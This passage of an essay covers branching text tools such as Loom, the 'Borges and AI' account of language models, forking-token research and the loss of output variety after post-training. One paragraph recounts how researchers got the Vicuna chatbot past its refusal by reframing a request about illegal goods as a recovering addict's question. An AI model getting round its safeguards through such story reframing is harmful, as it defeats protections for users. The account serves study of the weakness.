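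janus told a reader that the content was "very much due to me", despite having typed hardly any of it. The ideas were mostly ones that janus already had or was close to having, and janus had looked for passages that expressed them. That is a believable account of how selection works, but the finished essay can't confirm it, because it doesn't show what janus rejected. Another reader gave up on the essay after noticing a fake Richard Feynman quotation, and saw no reason to trust the rest. janus had warned that not everything in it was true. Still, choosing passages for their ideas evidently didn't remove the false ones.

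The 2021 paper offers a little evidence about how other people found this kind of writing. Five beta users produced the equivalent of thousands of pages with Reynolds and McDonell's interface. Three reported a new creative freedom, but flaws in the interface damaged users' sense that the writing was their own.

Very little follows from this. Even if the five had been a random sample of writers, three out of five would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. There was no comparison with an ordinary text editor, or with a tool that gives one continuation at a time. The number of pages is weak evidence too, since a single command can generate several. The complaint about ownership may be the most useful result, because the developers had no reason to exaggerate it. If selecting text is a form of writing, an interface that makes selecting awkward can leave people feeling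 they haven't written anything.

janus noticed another effect of seeing the alternatives. A user of a similar setup had warned that people who become immersed in generated conversations can be hurt by what the characters say. janus replied that seeing several continuations at once made this less likely, because any one remark was plainly just one of many that the model could have produced. This is one person's experience, and janus admitted to still being affected by remarks that felt true.

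### Later looms

"Loom" has since become a general name for tools of this kind. celeste's *Loom* (2023) brought the design to Obsidian, a note-taking program. A user presses two keys at any point in a note, and the plugin adds several continuations as branches. It had about 6,300 downloads at one count, but probably has fewer regular users, since people may download it more than once.

*logitloom* (2025), a newer tool, is for exploring trees of individual tokens, so it is suited more to examining a model than to writing a novel. It works with base models, but it works with chatbots only if the company that runs them lets users write the beginning of a reply. The tool needs this to go back to a token the model didn't choose and continue from there.

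coloom is for writing with several partners. In the test recorded in *First Cloth*, a person wrote the opening and the GPT-4 base model wrote the two branches. Claude, which had also programmed part of coloom that day, ended the love story with "(and so it goes)". Nobody continued the story about the boy, which broke off at the length limit in the middle of a sentence.

deepfates's *textile* turns the loom into a story game that looks like a Game Boy. Players move through the tree with the direction buttons, and can use models from several companies. It also has an "auto-loom" setting, in which the model generates some branches, judges which is best and continues from that one. The player then supplies the opening and leaves the selection, which was the human's main contribution to *Language Ex Machina*, to the model. On the "infinite" setting, it stops after 25 rounds.

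## Borges's garden as a description of what models do

Janus and colleagues came to branching text through physics, but Bottou and Schölkopf (2023) took their description of language models directly from Borges. In *Borges and AI*, they thought that science fiction about machines that wake up and rebel dominated the debate about AI, and that Borges's stories explained the technology better. Their account of how a model works begins with Albert's example of Fang and the stranger.

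### A machine that walks through the garden

Bottou and Schölkopf imagine a collection of every text that a person could read and at least superficially understand, whether or not anyone has written it. They then imagine a machine with a few words on a paper tape. The machine picks a random place in the collection where those words occur, copies the next word onto the tape, and repeats this with the longer text. The words on the tape therefore always belong to some plausible text. They call this machine a perfect language model.

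Each new word rules out all the texts that continue differently. If the machine adds "hides" after "A stranger calls at the door, and Fang", every text in which Fang kills the stranger at that point is ruled out. Infinitely many texts remain, and they fork again at the next word. Borges could describe a book containing all these texts without writing it, just as people can think about π without writing all its digits. Bottou and Schölkopf suggest that computers can approximate this collection of texts, as they approximate π.

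"Borges and AI" argues that neither truth nor intention affects what a language model writes, only "narrative necessity". The next word has to make sense in the story so far, which may include things that are false in the real world. Depending on the story, "Juliet" could be Shakespeare's heroine or a neighbour who loves cats. When the story needs a fact that the model lacks, the model invents a plausible one, which specialists call a hallucination. The user's words are also part of the story, so someone who writes like a professor correcting a weak student will tend to get a weak student's answers.

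This describes base models well, but it is too strong for current chatbots. Even a base model has some connection to the truth, because the likely continuation of a reliable encyclopaedia article is usually true. Developers also train reasoning models on problems where a program can check the final answer, which makes correct answers more probable in the subjects the training covers. Bottou and Schölkopf thought people might need separate "verification machines" to check the fiction against things like train timetables, and left open whether training could turn one kind of machine into the other.

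### The Purifiers

In "The Library of Babel", the Purifiers destroy books they consider worthless. Bottou and Schölkopf compare them to people who try to cut off unwanted branches of the garden. Some of these people believe that certain ideas are too terrible to express, even in fiction. A larger group wants to sell useful services, and an automated travel agent isn't useful if it sends tourists to a resort that exists only in a story. Both groups rely on post-training.

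In 2023, Bottou and Schölkopf showed how easily a chatbot's refusal could be bypassed. They asked Vicuna, a small open chatbot, where Jack could find illegal things, and it refused to answer. When they said that Jack was a recovering addict and asked which places in New York he should avoid, it gave them a list. The refusal had depended on the story around the request, so changing the story changed the response. They expected developers to respond by monitoring conversations and steering them towards safer storylines, and they worried about who would control this. If nearly everyone thinks with the help of language models, whoever decides what the models write has some power over what people think.

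### The other "Borges and AI"

Raley and Samolsky (2024) also use the title *Borges and AI*, for an article about authors. The title is a pun on "Borges and I", a very short piece in which the narrator complains that the famous writer called Borges is gradually taking over his life. As literary scholars, Raley and Samolsky recognise their own situation in it. Their published work has become training data, and they fear that models will be able to produce the work they would have written next. They report that when they gave ChatGPT their title and abstract, it produced some of their themes. This is weak evidence, because abstracts usually state an article's themes.

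Raley and Samolsky do not use the garden in their argument. Bottou and Schölkopf describe what a language model can write, while Raley and Samolsky are concerned with the people whose writing it learned from. The comparison with Ts'ui Pên's novel leaves those people out, because he wrote his book alone.

### What models learn from novels

Calling a language model a fiction machine doesn't mean it learned mainly from fiction. Still, about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction, according to an analysis cited in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026). To find out what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, an early Google model, one on two billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels.

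BERT guesses a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. On Wikipedia articles that neither copy had seen, the copy trained only on Wikipedia guessed 65% of the words correctly, and the copy also trained on novels guessed 63%. But the copy trained on novels did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "could", "would", "know" and "want". On unseen novels, it guessed 66% correctly and the Wikipedia-only copy guessed 54%.

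Unsurprisingly, training on novels helps a model predict novels. The improvement on Wikipedia is more informative because it suggests that the model learned something general from fiction about people who want things and consider what could happen. For each of fifty novelists, Roland and So also found the passage where training on fiction had helped the model most. All fifty passages had more than one character, and most came at a turning point in the story.

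Fang's meeting with the stranger would fit that pattern. However, BERT doesn't generate text from left to right as GPT models do, and it is tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to modern chatbots.

### Paths with weights

All the outcomes in Ts'ui Pên's novel occur, and none ranks above another. Bottou and Schölkopf's infinite collection has no ranking either, although their machine needs one. Infinitely many texts continue with "hides" and infinitely many with "kills", so counting texts can't show which word is more likely. Picking a text at random only makes sense if the texts have probabilities, which a real model learns in training.

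Users can change the weights with the temperature setting, and this can change which whole path is most likely. At a temperature of 1, the most likely path is the one on which Fang hides and lives, with a probability of 0.27. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 favors the likelier options more strongly at both forks. The probability of that path falls to 0.23, while each of the two paths that begin with a killing rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A reader of Ts'ui Pên's novel has no comparable way to make one outcome likelier than another.

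### Looking for the forks

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether single tokens can send a text in a different direction. It compares the tree of possible texts to Borges's garden, and cites the story along with Bottou and Schölkopf and an essay by janus on Loom.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a question and recorded one answer, taking the most likely token at every step. At each position in that answer, they then tried every token that had at least a 5% probability and had the model finish the answer 30 times from each one. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation. This gave them the probability of each final answer at every position, and they used a statistical model to look for sudden jumps in these probabilities. A jump marks a forking token, one whose choice sharply changes the rest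 of the text.

One question involved an American actress born on 19 June 1972. During the first part of the model's response, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, an actress born in 1967. From that point, almost all the continuations gave Mia Sara as the final answer.

Other forks were harder to foresee. In one maths problem, the correct answer was the most likely one at the start. An opening bracket then made $3,528 the most likely answer, and a different token in its place made $504 the most likely, but both were wrong.

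The analysis used about a million tokens for each answer, so Bigelow and colleagues could afford only about 30 questions per task:

| Task | What the model had to do | Questions with at least one fork |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
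| GSM8k | Solve school maths problems | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| CoinFlip | Keep track of whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

Stories had few forks, which is surprising because the comparison began with a novel. But the experiment only recorded which of the two endings each story reached, so Fang could have hidden or fled along the way without producing a fork in the data.

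Forking tokens weren't just unlikely tokens that threw the model off course. Many of the clearest ones had a high probability.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often the model would complete an answer without sampling a token that changed the likely outcome. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across the tasks, which would make the model's answers very unstable. The coin-flip task casts doubt on this. Its average was 20%, yet most of the model's answers were nearly certain from the first token, which could hardly be true if four in five contained a token that changed the likely outcome.

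Thirty continuations also leave a lot of room for chance. If half of all continuations lead to a certain answer, an estimate from 30 of them will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 for an estimate from 1,000. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) studied two other, fairly small models, using 200 continuations per token on a set of 100 exam questions and 1,000 on two questions. Most of the fluctuations disappeared, leaving long stretches where the probabilities stayed flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp jumps between them. So the forks are real but rare, while in Ts'ui Pên's novel every event is a fork.

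The 2024 paper suggests that people and models respond differently to a wrong word. Someone who says that Billy woke up in a "hole" when they meant "hotel" will probably correct the mistake, but a model might continue with a story about a hole. This is Bottou and Schölkopf's narrative necessity applied to a single word. Reasoning models can correct themselves more easily because they can reject an earlier step in their written reasoning.

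### Forks in reasoning

The word "wait" often marks such a turn. It is among the most uncertain tokens that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, found in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means "add up over all the tokens". Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin toss, and 1.03 for Fang's first fork.

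Of over a million tokens of reasoning about competition maths, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens included "however", "suppose" and "because", which often introduce a new step. The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

Wang and colleagues then used this in reinforcement learning, adjusting the model on only the 20% of its tokens with the highest entropy instead of on all of them. The largest model they trained, Qwen3-32B, scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, against 45.6% with ordinary training. On the 2024 problems it scored 63.5% against 55.8%. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to two or three problems. The smallest model gained about one percentage point. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made the results much worse.

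In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy, where the model was least certain of the next token, were the same before and after reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues call all these high-entropy tokens forking tokens, but some of the uncertainty is only about wording, a problem their measure shares with adaptive branching in Loom. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a token where the choice is between "company" and "company's". The paper instead looks for forks by sampling continuations, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

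*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a fork that changed a model's answer. A small Llama model was solving a problem about a birthday party and wrote "There are 4 friends". Its top choice for the next token was a comma, and after the comma it left the host out of the count. With its preference for common tokens reduced, the model wrote "invited" instead, included the host and got the right answer. This is one of three hand-picked examples, so it doesn't show how common such forks are.

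*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses forks in a model's reasoning to search for better answers. The method generates one line of reasoning, finds the tokens the model was least confident about, and samples new paths from those points. It automates a Loom user's decision about where to go back and branch.

### How post-training narrows the tree

Entropy can also measure how wide the tree is. If e, about 2.718, is raised to the power of the entropy, the result is the equivalent number of equally likely options. Fang's first fork has three options but counts as 2.8, because they aren't equally likely. At a temperature of 0.5 it counts as 2.3. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, averaged this over whole texts:

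B = exp(H / N)

In this formula, H is the entropy of the whole text, N is the number of tokens, and B is the branching factor, the average number of plausible next tokens.

They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama models on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of the text, the drop could be much larger, from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of 62 billion equally likely openings, and the post-trained model about six.

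The branching factor also tended to fall as a text got longer, in both kinds of model. This resembles the narrowing that Bottou and Schölkopf describe but differs from it, because every new word rules out texts but can increase the number of options for the next word. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued.

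Temperature has less effect when the tree is narrow. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and another has the rest, a temperature of 2 only lowers the first to about 0.97. Gwern's *Mode collapse* even calls the setting useless in tuned models. Yang and colleagues' results are more mixed. They raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens. On science and maths questions, the 70-billion-parameter base model's accuracy fell from 78% to 63.5%, while its post-trained version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. But the setting still mattered for a smaller post-trained model, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 50.5%.

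janus had noticed the narrowing early on. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus described a tuned GPT-3 model that was extremely confident about very specific outcomes, with no apparent reason to be. janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training. It later emerged that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated examples, and janus apologised for helping to spread the mistake. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that this model narrowed more than models trained with human feedback.

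Newer work also suggests that imitating examples can cause much of the loss of variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's variety and the final assistant kept 34%. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93%. Nearly all of the reasoning model's loss occurred when it learned to imitate about 2.3 million answers written by two other models.

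Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm, but that doesn't explain the results for creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the post-trained models' to about 2.6. The reasoning model's stories became more alike even though their vocabulary became more varied. An AI judge still preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

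Using larger models doesn't restore the variety lost in post-training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and compared details such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap between base and post-trained models but didn't close it. Springer and colleagues then trained a model to write a short description of a text's content before the text itself, and protected its choice of descriptions during post-training. This closed about 85% of the gap for stories.

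The narrowing goes well beyond what Bottou and Schölkopf's Purifiers wanted, since it also reduces variety that few people would object to, such as fairy tales with unusual heroes. Yang and colleagues had a base model write answers, but let a post-trained model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to lower the branching factor. This suggests that the base model already contained the narrow paths and that post-training mainly steers towards them rather than cutting off other branches.

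The other branches may keep a small probability, and users can sometimes reach them by changing the story, as Bottou and Schölkopf did with Jack. So the garden is still a good picture of what a chatbot could write, but a poor guide to what it usually writes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story and keeps pressing "regenerate" will often get much the same story in different words.
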